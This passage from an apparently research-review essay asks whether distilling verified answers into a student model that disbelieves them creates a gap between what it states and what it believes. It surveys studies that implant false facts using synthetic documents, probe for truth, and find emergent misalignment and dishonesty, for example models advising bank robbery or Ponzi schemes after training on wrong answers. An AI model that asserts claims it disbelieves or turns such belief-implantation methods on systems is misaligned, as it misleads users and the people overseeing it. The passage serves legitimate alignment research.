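Editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in other tasks but often abandoned it under challenge. Models trained on documents generally used the fact and stuck to it when challenged, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent in the debate. The table summarises the results for document training. Its last column reports a stricter probe run on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

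| Kind of falsehood | Example | Used in other tasks | Kept under challenge | Facts the stricter probe detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually | Usually | None |
| Earlier recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually | Usually | 2 of 5 |
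| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Usually | All |
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Less often | All |

The model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. It may treat different things as true in different settings.

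More reasoning didn't weaken the beliefs much. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the falsehoods in Qwen3-32B and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning before answering. While reasoning, the model rarely switched between the false claim and the true one, in either direction. The beliefs persisted, but the researchers note that this may be because developers haven't trained models to question their own beliefs.

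### What the probes detected

The ordinary truth probe was trained on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. In models trained on documents, it mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. But it gave similar results for prompted models, which often dropped the claim when pressed. Passing this probe is therefore weak evidence of a stable belief.

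For the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model, and added 20 true facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. They included implanted truths so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents. If it still classified an unseen implanted falsehood as false, some direction in the activations must separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

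This probe detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove, however, that the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on features connected with hypothetical scenarios and with how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have detected that style.

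For events after the training data ends, Slocum and colleagues chose surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted the claim that they hadn't happened. The original model often agreed with these claims already, so training had little to change. Distillation would have to do the opposite and convince the student that a surprising event had happened. The successes in this category are therefore weak evidence about whether the student would come to believe that the conductor has died.

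The falsehoods about earlier recent events are a closer comparison because, like many verified corrections, they contradict something in the training data without conflicting with basic knowledge. How likely the original model found a claim, measured by the probability it gave the false option on multiple-choice questions, also accounted for roughly 60% of the variation on most tests. A developer could use the same measure to guess which verified answers a student will come to believe, though the relationship rests on 24 claims, all of them false.

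### Abrupt replacement under repetition

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, looked at how a belief changes during training. They continued the pre-training of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts, varying the share of texts that gave a false alternative. For example, some texts called the rubber object that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The belief measure was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

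$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y*<sup>+</sup> is the correct answer and *y*<sup>−</sup> is the false one. If a model gives "puck" 80% and "ball" 10%, the difference is log 8, or about 2.1. A negative value means the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the correct one.

When a tenth of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. When half were false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and when nine tenths or more were false, they gave it more than 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The share of answers that matched neither option stayed between roughly 25% and 35%, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones, and vague answers did not increase.

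Preferences also changed abruptly, staying level for long periods and then shifting quickly towards the false answer. When the model trained only on false texts, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. The scoring may explain part of this abruptness, since a measure that records only which answer the model prefers will jump even if the gap between the answers closes gradually. But if the pattern holds for distillation, a student could keep its old preference through many training steps, then change within a few.

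Churina and colleagues describe this as replacement of the model's internal factual representations. Their belief measure alone can't establish that, because training on a text directly raises the probability of the answer in it, so they also decoded which answer each layer favoured. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on falsehoods, the average preference for the correct answer collapsed in about the last third of the layers. For some questions, the correct answer was still favoured until layer 26 of 36. The model's beliefs could have changed, but it could also still store the truth and swap the answer near the end, much like the models trained on Bob's errors.

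Copying activations from a clean model into the trained one restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. This doesn't show that the trained model still represented the correct answer, because the copied activations contain the clean model's answer.

Other tests suggest that the training changed more than the models' wording. Correct answers also became less common when the researchers asked in Russian, a language absent from the training texts. In Russian, however, the models repeated the trained falsehoods less often and gave unclear answers more often. An early version claimed that helium has four protons when asked to justify an incorrect atomic number for it. The prompt supplied the incorrect number, so this may only show that the model can argue for an answer it is given.

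The largest shifts were on common, concrete facts, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that falsehoods contradicting basic knowledge produced the shallowest beliefs. The two studies used different models and facts, but one possible explanation is that output probabilities on a familiar question can shift a lot while the model's related knowledge changes little. The model's statements would then change more than its beliefs.

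### Believing a fact given in the prompt

Some distillation methods put the verified answer in the teacher's input, but the teacher may not believe it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that an ordinary model often does not believe what is in its prompt. Qwen3-8B sometimes went along with a false fact in its prompt, but when it did, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

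Researchers tried to train a model to treat any fact in a marked part of the prompt as its own knowledge. Each training example consisted of a fact followed by a document that assumed it, and the loss covered only the document. They then tested the model on facts absent from training. They measured its belief rate, the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

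That increase combines two changes, since the model learned to rely on the fact more often and to cite the prompt less often when it did. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts and up to 500 documents for each, the share of responses that acted on the fact rose from 0.30 to 0.57, while the share that did so without citing the prompt rose from 0.08 to 0.32. An honest model should cite the prompt when it passes on a claim it doesn't believe.

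The new model came close to models trained separately on each fact when it had to work out consequences or make estimates, but it gave way more easily when a user questioned its answer twice. Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a layer's activations are pushing the output towards, to count words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words surfaced often when the original model processed a false fact from its prompt, but in the trained model they were about as rare as they were for true facts.

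This suggests that the trained model wasn't just repeating a claim it had marked as false. It also suggests a risk in distillation. If a teacher gives a verified answer from its prompt while representing it as false, the student learns the answer without any evidence that the teacher believes it. The study used falsehoods, so we don't know whether the same happens with a truth that the teacher disbelieves.

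The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt, including in their reasoning. The belief rate rose again, and on some tests it matched that of models trained on a single fact. But this reward is nearly the same as the belief measure, and Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more strongly. Plain question-and-answer training contaminates neutral questions in the same way.

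### Short answers and explanatory documents

A distilled answer is usually a short reply to a question, such as "No, she died in March," whereas the documents in these experiments mention a fact in many settings, connect it with other facts and describe what follows from it.

Slocum and colleagues tested how much this variety matters by keeping the number of training texts at 40,000 and varying how many different instructions produced them. The least varied set contained only paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on that set did about as well as the others on direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on tasks that used the fact indirectly.

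This is the clearest evidence that training can produce the same statements with different amounts of belief behind them. A developer who asked only direct questions would see little difference between the two models. Even the paraphrases, which restated a description several paragraphs long, contained much more context than a typical distilled answer.

Realistic documents also worked better than plain expository text of the same total length. Training on conversations in which an assistant explained and defended the false fact worked as well as training on documents, provided that the loss also covered the user's messages. Belief was weaker when the loss covered only the assistant's replies, as it usually does in distillation. These replies were long and gave reasons. The study did not include training on bare short answers, but the findings suggest that they would change belief least.

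It isn't clear that the reasons themselves persuade the model. Documents that cited famous institutions worked no better than documents that cited invented ones or none. It mattered more that the documents stated the fact clearly and were consistent with the description. A warning at the top of each document that its contents were false made little difference except for the most blatant claims, although the models could recognise the documents as false when asked. A note that an expert had verified an answer might therefore do little to make a student believe it. Explanations may help mainly because they place the fact in more contexts.

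An explicit instruction to pretend had a much stronger effect. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations whose system prompt called the facts false and told the model to act as if they were true. When the researchers removed this prompt for testing, the models no longer gave answers consistent with the false facts. The researchers suggest that the training had changed a role-playing part of the model rather than its ordinary beliefs. Distillation includes no such instruction, but if every verified answer has the same distinctive form, a student might learn to associate the answers with that form, as the models in the Alice and Bob experiment associated theirs with a name.

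Documents cost more than short answers. Writing 40,000 documents for a single fact cost about $16 or $80, depending on the model used. For the more plausible falsehoods, 10,000 documents were usually enough on direct questions, which would cost $4 or $20. A developer could limit the expense by writing documents only for answers that the student disbelieves. Training on documents may also have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, though training on true documents might not cause this.

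### Tests with true corrections

In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) edited models toward true answers. Their test, HalluEditBench, consists of questions that a model has answered wrongly, and they call these wrong answers hallucinations. Earlier tests were built without checking that the model's answers were wrong, and on three of them Llama 2 7B answered between 37% and 61% of the questions correctly before any editing. For each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues selected about 2,000 wrong answers and tried to correct them with seven methods, three of which were forms of fine-tuning.

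In one of the researchers' examples, a model might name Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, although Jakub Pachocki has since succeeded him. After correcting the model, they repeat the question, reword it, reverse it, and ask another question that depends on the answer, such as where the chief scientist was born. They also tell the model that its new answer is wrong to see whether it changes that answer.

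The corrections changed the models' answers to direct questions much more than their answers to other kinds of questions. One fine-tuning method scored close to 100% on the older tests but only about 60% on two of the models' verified errors. Changing the weights improved answers to reworded, reversed and multiple-choice questions slightly at best, and sometimes made them worse. Most edited models did worse than before on questions that needed two or more steps.

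The most extreme result came from GRACE, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and looks up a stored correction when a question matches one it has stored. It was among the best at correcting answers to the original question but lowered accuracy on the variations, so in effect it tied the right answer to one wording.

These results suggest that a short correction often changes only the statement, but they don't establish this, partly because the multi-step questions may be too hard for models of this size. Putting the corrected fact in the prompt improved performance on those questions only slightly, so some failures probably reflect weak reasoning.

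The models' starting beliefs are also uncertain. Before any correction, they already answered some of the reworded questions correctly, so their original errors on those facts were unstable. They might have been guessing or failing to retrieve an answer they had learned. HalluEditBench doesn't separate these cases from false beliefs, and it doesn't use probes to check what the models represent as true after the correction.

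Shenfeld and colleagues also used true facts, about natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. But the model presumably had no view on them, so the answers were unknown to it rather than disbelieved. The 20 true facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted come closer to a test with probes, but they served as a control, and the researchers don't report that the model disbelieved them beforehand.

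None of these tests measures whether a student that firmly believes a falsehood comes to believe the verified truth, so *f* is unknown for ordinary distillation. The experiments with falsehoods show that *f* can be high when training uses many varied documents and the claim is plausible to the model. The evidence from short corrections suggests a lower value, but it is based on changes in behaviour and includes questions on which the model may have had no belief.

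A researcher could estimate *f* by giving the student tasks that depend on answers it initially disbelieved. Suppose that the student uses the verified fact in 15% of such tasks before training and 55% afterwards, and that it uses comparable facts it has always believed in 80%. Then *f* is roughly

$$\frac{55 - 15}{80 - 15} \approx 0.62$$

If the student initially disbelieves the correct answers to 20 questions, about 8 of its new answers would be true statements that it still doesn't believe. This estimate assumes that the student uses a newly acquired belief as readily as an old one.

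## Whether statements against belief spread to other behaviour

If a student gives eight true answers that it doesn't believe, it is dishonest on eight questions. The harm would be greater if learning those answers also changed how it behaves elsewhere. Fine-tuning can have such effects, as in emergent misalignment, where narrow harmful training makes a model behave worse more broadly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

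Bad advice about cars is dangerous as well as false, so this doesn't show that falsehood alone causes the problem. Two experiments from 2026 used false answers with no harmful content, and their results differ.

### Harmless answers of increasing wrongness

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They told the model to answer incorrectly, then had it rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version from 1 to 10, and they sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness with 1,672 questions each. They removed the instructions before training, so the model trained only on questions and answers. Control sets contained correct answers.

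One trivia question was where to go to see the Eiffel Tower. A sample answer from the lowest level was Madrid, one from the middle level was London, and one from the highest level placed the tower "floating in the Gulf of Mexico". The scale is rough, since Madrid is no closer to the truth than London, but the top-level answer is clearly absurd.

The researchers then asked the trained models two sets of open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, one from the original work on emergent misalignment and the other from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training. The correlations were above 0.8 on the first set and above 0.7 on the second.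 Scores on a general knowledge test changed little, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the result.

### Three measures that disagree

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also measured what the trained models believed about new questions in the same subjects. Each model's written answers were about as wrong as those in its training set, but when it chose from six lettered options, it still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The more wrong the training answers were, the less clearly a truth probe separated answers of that kind from true ones.

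A model trained on the most absurd level might therefore write that the Eiffel Tower is in the Gulf of Mexico, choose Paris from a list, and represent the two claims similarly in its activations. The researchers call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

The results on both belief measures have other possible explanations. The training pairs contained no lettered options, so the habit of answering wrongly may not have carried over to that format. The probe result may be an effect of misalignment rather than a cause. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment rotates a model's truth direction, with a cosine of about 0.58 between the old and new directions, so a probe trained before the rotation could do worse even if the model still represented the tower as being in Paris. They also trained a model only to write insecure code,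 with no factual claims in the data, and it came to represent denials of historical atrocities as closer to true.

### One false fact at a time

Developers do update individual facts in a model, though they rarely train one on thousands of absurd answers. So Villegas-Suarez and colleagues collected 20 facts and kept the 12 for which a probe showed that the original model believed the true version. One was that the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. They wrote 120 questions for each fact. Some asked about the fact directly, and others only depended on it, such as a request from a Londoner to plan a weekend in Paris.

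They generated false answers in two ways. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to acknowledge that this was false. In the immersive version, the prompt described a world in which Remain had won, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. The researchers again removed the prompts before training, so the coherent story could reach the trained model only through the answers.

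After training, they calculated how much of the belief in the true version had survived:

$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

Here *s̄*<sub>true</sub> and *s̄*<sub>false</sub> are the probe's average scores for statements of the true and false versions, and σ is the standard deviation of its scores on unrelated prompts. If statements that Leave won average 0.9, statements that Remain won average 0.3, and σ is 0.2, then *m* is 3. A negative *m* means the model represents the false version as closer to true than the true version.

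Every trained model asserted the false version in its answers. Among those trained on the instructed answers, misalignment correlated with *m* at 0.96 on the original questions and 0.77 on the AISI ones. A claim about Pluto was an outlier, causing more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted. In the comparison of the two framings, the 0.96 correlation excludes Pluto.

The immersive answers left most models with a negative *m* and caused less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. On the remaining fact, a claim about mitochondria, the two versions tied on the AISI questions, but the immersive version did better on the original questions.

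This is the best evidence that a gap between statement and belief can affect other behaviour, because the models said the same false things but differed in what they represented. But the probe results from the two experiments are hard to reconcile. Misalignment was highest where the probe separated truth from falsehood most clearly in the single-fact experiment, but where it separated them least in the graded-answer experiment. A single false fact may leave the model's general representation of truth intact while thousands of absurd answers disrupt it, but the paper doesn't establish this.

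The 12 facts also differ in more than surviving belief, ranging from basic knowledge, such as which ocean is largest, to news, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. A false answer about the ocean contradicts a firmer belief than one about the prize, and it also looks more like a deliberate lie. At the same level of surviving belief, the instructed framing caused more misalignment than the immersive one, and the researchers acknowledge that *m* alone doesn't predict the rate.

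### Mistaken guesses about authors

In the other experiment, researchers trained Qwen 2.5 32B on its own guesses about the gender of bloggers. They gave it 400 blog posts by writers whose gender was on record and asked it to reason from the text to a firm answer. It was wrong 29% of the time. One false training set contained the responses with wrong answers. For another, the researchers took the 284 responses with correct answers and switched the last word from "male" to "female" or the reverse, but left the reasoning unchanged. They compared each set with a matching set of true answers.

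The researchers then looked for dishonesty on unrelated tasks. One test had 90 questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and a judge model scored how far each answer adopted the official framing and how far it avoided the question. Both scores were the same whether the model had been trained on false answers or true ones. Official framing fell by about 14 points in all four cases, so the training did change the model. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern.

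The model may not have known that its guesses were wrong, in which case the training taught it nothing about saying what it disbelieves. To test this, the researchers sampled 16 answers for each post, kept persuasive wrong ones, and used a probe to check what the model represented before it began to reason. The probe identified the correct gender in 74% of the 34 responses they kept.

Of the training versions, only the one using these 34 responses increased official framing, and the effect was weak. It made no difference on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own answers under pressure. Telling the model in the training prompt that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect.

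The 74% means that the probe contradicted the model's answer in about 25 cases and agreed with it in about 9. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 85%. The researchers also trained the probe on the authors' recorded genders, so its success shows that the activations contained information about gender. This is weaker than showing that the model had a belief it would act on.

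### Which differences could explain the results

| | Graded wrong answers | Single false facts | Guesses about authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior belief in the truth | Stronger at higher levels of wrongness | Strong, confirmed with a probe | Weak, with 29% of guesses wrong |
| Training answers | From small slips to absurdities | One false claim and its consequences | Plausible guesses with reasons |
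| Amount of training data | 1,672 questions per level | 120 questions per fact | 284 responses in one set, 34 in another |
| Later tests | Open-ended questions that can bring out misaligned answers | The same questions | Censored subjects, MASK and other tests |

The difference in prior belief could explain much of the contrast. If misalignment depends on how strongly a model disbelieves its training answers, training on uncertain guesses about an author's gender should cause very little. The mildest arithmetic errors, which the model presumably disbelieved more firmly, led to misaligned answers only 4% of the time.

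An answer's wrongness is harder to separate from the model's disbelief in it, because models disbelieve the most absurd answers most. Other studies don't find a simple relationship between how wrong answers are and how much misalignment they cause. Wang and colleagues found that subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice, though their scoring excluded some absurd replies as incoherent.

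Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong material. They measured the deception rate, which is how often the model's reasoning agreed with its belief but its final answer contradicted that belief. For mathematics, the rate was 24.0% after correct answers, 24.3% after subtle errors and 31.1% after severe ones. For computer code, the rate was higher after subtle errors (31.6%) than after severe ones (26.8%).

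The small amount of data might explain why the 34 responses had so little effect. It explains the main result of the author experiment less convincingly, because that experiment used up to 284 responses, and the sets for single facts weren't much larger, at 400 or more answers each.

The outcome tests also measured different things. A model that recommends a Ponzi scheme because it believes the advice is good is misaligned but not dishonest. The questions in *Knowingly Wrong* can therefore detect generally worse behaviour without showing that the model has become more willing to contradict its beliefs. MASK tests that willingness more directly, and training on wrong answers can affect the results. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the honesty score on one group of MASK scenarios was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. On another group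 of scenarios, the score was higher after training on wrong mathematics.

The reasoning in the author experiment may also have mattered. A response that weighs clues in a blog post and reaches the wrong conclusion looks like an honest mistake. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026, *Conditional misalignment*) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with a system prompt that asked for them. With that prompt present at test time, the model gave misaligned replies 6.3% of the time if it had trained on the final answers alone, and 3.1% if the training text also contained reasoning, which typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer.

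*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the lack of an effect. It argues that standard fine-tuning shapes "a model's actions, not beliefs", so training a model to lie more often may teach it only a simple reflex. A reflex for answering questions about blog authors would not obviously affect answers about censorship. But this can't be true of all such training, because in the single-fact results, 120 questions about one harmless fact were enough to change unrelated behaviour.

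Weak prior belief seems the most likely explanation, but nobody has varied the strength of the belief while keeping the task the same. Researchers could do so with posts that make the author's gender obvious, for example by mentioning her pregnancy. If training on wrong answers for those posts caused broad misalignment, but training on wrong answers for ambiguous posts did not, the two experiments would no longer conflict.

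### From false answers to true ones the student disbelieves

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that their findings also apply to true updates, because an update that contradicts what the model knows "looks the same as a false fact" to it. On this view, training a student to answer that the conductor died in March could worsen its behaviour in general if it still represents her as alive.

The experiment didn't test whether training a model on truths it doesn't believe causes misalignment. The control sets taught only truths the model already believed, so the lack of misalignment from them doesn't answer the question. The excluded facts were all about events after the training data ended, and the model either believed the false version or had no view. Training on the true outcomes of those events would have been much closer to distillation.

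The other studies leave the same gap. GPT-4o wrote the correct advice in Wang and colleagues' control sets, so most of it presumably matched the model's beliefs. *Knowingly Wrong* also covers only Qwen and Gemma models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Other fine-tuning methods might leave more or less of the old belief in place.

The case for expecting the same harm is:

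1. Training on a verified answer that the student disbelieves can leave it stating the answer while representing the opposite as true.
2. Models in this condition became more misaligned the more of their original belief survived.
3. The student can judge whether an answer is true only from what it already represents and from the training text.
4. So a true answer that the student disbelieves can do the same harm as a false one.

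The second step relies on a correlation across 12 facts, and surviving belief may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues give a different explanation, that training on wrong answers strengthens features in the model that correspond to a malicious character. Strengthening one such feature in the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and suppressing that feature in the trained models made them less misaligned. If the student learns what kind of speaker would give the training answers, the effect depends on whether those answers look like lies or like answers from someone better informed.

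A model instructed to be wrong wrote the false answers, and traces of those instructions may remain in the text, which could affect whether training on it changes other behaviour. A classifier that only counted words could tell instructed answers from immersive ones 89.3% of the time, although this fell to 59.6% for a fact it hadn't seen. Verified answers would have no such traces, because the teacher writing them is trying to report what a search found.

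But they aren't necessary for misalignment. Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning that rewarded a model's own incorrect answers. Some of those answers were harmful advice, so the result may not carry over to incorrect answers about harmless facts.

Most verified answers will also agree with the student's beliefs. In the earlier invented example, the student already knew 55 of the 100 answers and disbelieved 20. A speaker who is right about everything the student can check is more plausibly well informed than dishonest, so the student has some reason to accept the other answers. In *Knowingly Wrong*, by contrast, every answer in each false set was wrong.

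Adding good answers to bad ones doesn't reliably remove the harm. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. If most of the verified answers that a student disbelieves concern recent deaths, a similar effect might appear only in conversations about people who have died, where a standard test would miss it. Poisonous recipes are far more harmful than a correct date of death, so the size of this effect is little help in predicting the effect of verified answers.

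Hu and colleagues found that a small amount of bad data can lower a model's score even on an ordinary honesty test. When 1% of the training examples were wrong and harmful medical answers, the MASK honesty score fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and by about 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the original models.

The results for immersive answers suggest that a coherent account leaves less of the old belief in place and does less harm. A short verified answer doesn't provide one, but a true answer may need it less if it fits the student's other knowledge.

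A model may have no old belief about some new facts. Sutradhar and Roger say the model has "no prior to overcome" for events after its training data ends. That description fits the name of the conductor's successor better than the conductor's death.

True answers seem likely to cause less misalignment than the false answers in *Knowingly Wrong*, because few of them will look absurd to the student and the other answers in the training data will mostly match its beliefs. But this prediction is based on experiments with falsehoods, and those experiments don't show how much harm would remain.

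A direct test would use events whose true outcome the student firmly disbelieves. One copy of the student would learn the true outcomes from a teacher with real search results. A second would learn false outcomes that the student disbelieves just as strongly, from the same teacher with fabricated search results, so that neither training set contained traces of an instruction to lie. A third would learn only truths it already believed. The researchers would then measure how much of the original belief survived training, and ask all three copies both the standard questions and questions that resemble the training pairs. If the copy trained on disbelieved truths became as misaligned as the one trained on falsehoods, training on disbelieved statements would be enough to cause misalignment, even when the statements were true. If it behaved like the copy trained on truths it already believed, the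 case for warning about true updates would be much weaker.

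## Training targets that take the student's knowledge into account

Plain distillation gives the student the same target whether or not the student believes the verified answer. A developer who has tested the student before training can instead omit facts the student lacks from the target, or include an admission of ignorance, a level of confidence or the source of the answer. Most of these changes reduce accuracy somewhat, and their effect on honesty depends largely on how well the developer has judged what the student knows.

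### Keeping only what the student can already say

The simplest change is to drop every question whose verified answer the student doesn't already give. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tests one such method, FT-TOP, on Llama 3.2 3B. Compared with fine-tuning on all the answers, FT-TOP lowered accuracy from 31.0% to 29.5% on general questions and from 20.4% to 17.2% on medical ones, but raised it from 62.7% to 63.9% on science questions. The student never trains on a refusal, so it still answers every question.

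The student can also write its own training targets. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) arrived at this idea in *FLAME* through a pilot study that resembles distillation from a teacher with more compute than the student. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. For 183 other people, evidence supported 39.1% of the claims in the original model's biographies when it wrote from memory and 55.4% when it used retrieval. The student trained on the retrieval-backed biographies scored 35.7%, slightly below the 37.9% of the student trained on those written from memory. Both students made about 13.5 correct claims per biography, but the retrieval-trained student made 23.7 errors and the other made 21.8.

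That difference is small, and a teacher with nearly half its claims unsupported is a poor substitute for a verified one. The difference was much larger in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. Training the model to prefer retrieval-backed biographies to its own lowered the score to 23.5%, while training it on its own biographies, ranked by how factual they were, raised the score to 41.6%.

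FLAME therefore uses the student's own responses as targets when a request needs facts, and human-written responses for other requests, such as stories. Compared with the standard procedure, FLAME with preference training added scored 5.6 points higher on biographies and was about as good on general instructions, winning 51.2% of comparisons.

*Stick to What You Know* compares FLAME with three other methods, using the same 3,468 prompts for all of them:

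- **UNIT<sub>cut</sub>** removes claims from the reference answer if the student gives them a low probability.
- **Evidence Rewrite** has the student write a response, checks each claim against Wikipedia, and uses a second model to compose an answer from the supported claims.
- **Recall Rewrite** tests each claim in the reference answer with five questions and samples two replies to each from the student. It keeps the claim if at least two questions get a reply that supports it and at most two get one that contradicts it.

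The table shows how Qwen 3 4B did on biographies of 500 people after each kind of training. The number of unsupported claims is an estimate from the other figures.

| Training targets | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0 |
| UNIT<sub>cut</sub> | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1 |
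| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2 |

FLAME didn't help in this comparison. UNIT<sub>cut</sub> removed about a third of the unsupported claims and kept almost all the supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but it also removed half the supported ones and made the student refuse half the requests. Most of these refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary student had made things up.

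Recall Rewrite looks better than this on FActScore, a common factuality score, which rises from 34.1 to 76.4. But FActScore counts every refusal as fully supported, so a student that refused every request would score 100. The 252 refusals alone contribute about 50 points to Recall Rewrite's final score.

A model that makes fewer unsupported claims probably also makes fewer claims it doesn't believe, though none of these experiments measured belief. Evidence Rewrite comes closest to distillation that is both accurate and honest, because the student produced each claim and a check confirmed it. But the student may have guessed some of the confirmed claims. None of these filters would teach a student that the conductor has died if it thinks she is alive, because it won't write that she died.

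### Saying "I don't know"

Dropping a question doesn't teach the student how to handle similar ones. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) instead keep the questions that a model gets wrong and train it to express uncertainty about them. They report that this behavior carries over to other tasks.

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama 2 Chat 13B to each of 8,000 trivia questions. If at least one was correct, they used a correct answer as the training target. Otherwise the target was an apology for being unable to answer. They also trained a comparison model with the reference answer in place of the apology, which is close to plain distillation.

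| Training | Trivia accuracy (%) | Declined, among questions it got wrong before and still couldn't answer (%) | Declined, among questions it got right before (%) | Accuracy on familiar questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reference answers | 71.5 | 0 | 0 | 87.7 |
| "I don't know" targets | 71.3 | 47.7 | 9.9 | 95.9 |
| The same, with confidence in words | 73.3 | 58.9 | 10.7 | 96.8 |
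| One target for each sampled answer | 68.9 | 67.7 | 15.9 | 96.2 |

The last column covers 1,000 questions whose answers the model was very likely to know. Training on reference answers lowered the score there by 12 points and never led the model to decline. The model trained this way also declined none of 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which it couldn't have known about. On those questions, the model with plain "I don't know" targets declined 34.2%, and one that also stated a numerical confidence declined 87.3%.

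Accuracy held up partly because Yang and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer, even alongside an apology. Their honesty score averages how often the model declines questions it can't answer and how rarely it declines questions it could answer before training. Both measures depend on whether answers are correct. If a student firmly believes the conductor is alive, all ten of its answers will be wrong and its new target will be "I don't know". Giving that response would raise the student's honesty score, even though the student would be denying a view it holds.

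*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* replaces the division into known and unknown with a graded score. The student answers each training question five times, and the share of correct answers, *k*, sets the weight of that question in the loss:

$$w = \frac{5k + 1}{6}$$

A question has a weight of 1 if the student always gets it right, 1/2 if it gets it right twice, and 1/6 if it never does. In the last case, the target is the verified answer followed by a special token that means "I don't know". One student trained this way gave the wrong birthplace for a television host, as an ordinarily trained student did, but marked the answer as doubtful.

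With the new method, accuracy on general questions was 29.8%, compared with 31.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The new method marked 11.4% of its correct answers as doubtful, while R-Tuning with the same token marked 50.2%. But it also marked fewer of its wrong answers, about 56% compared with about 90% for R-Tuning, as calculated from the published figures. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from marking fewer answers overall.

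The developer also has to test the student under the conditions it will run in. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) sets refusal targets based on what a model knows when it has retrieved documents. A distilled student won't have those documents, so testing it with them would count the teacher's knowledge as the student's.

### Why scoring only correctness favours guessing

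A developer comparing several versions of a student may still reject one that has learned to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual scoring penalises declining. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero, so the best strategy is never to decline. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers this way, and the other gave only partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

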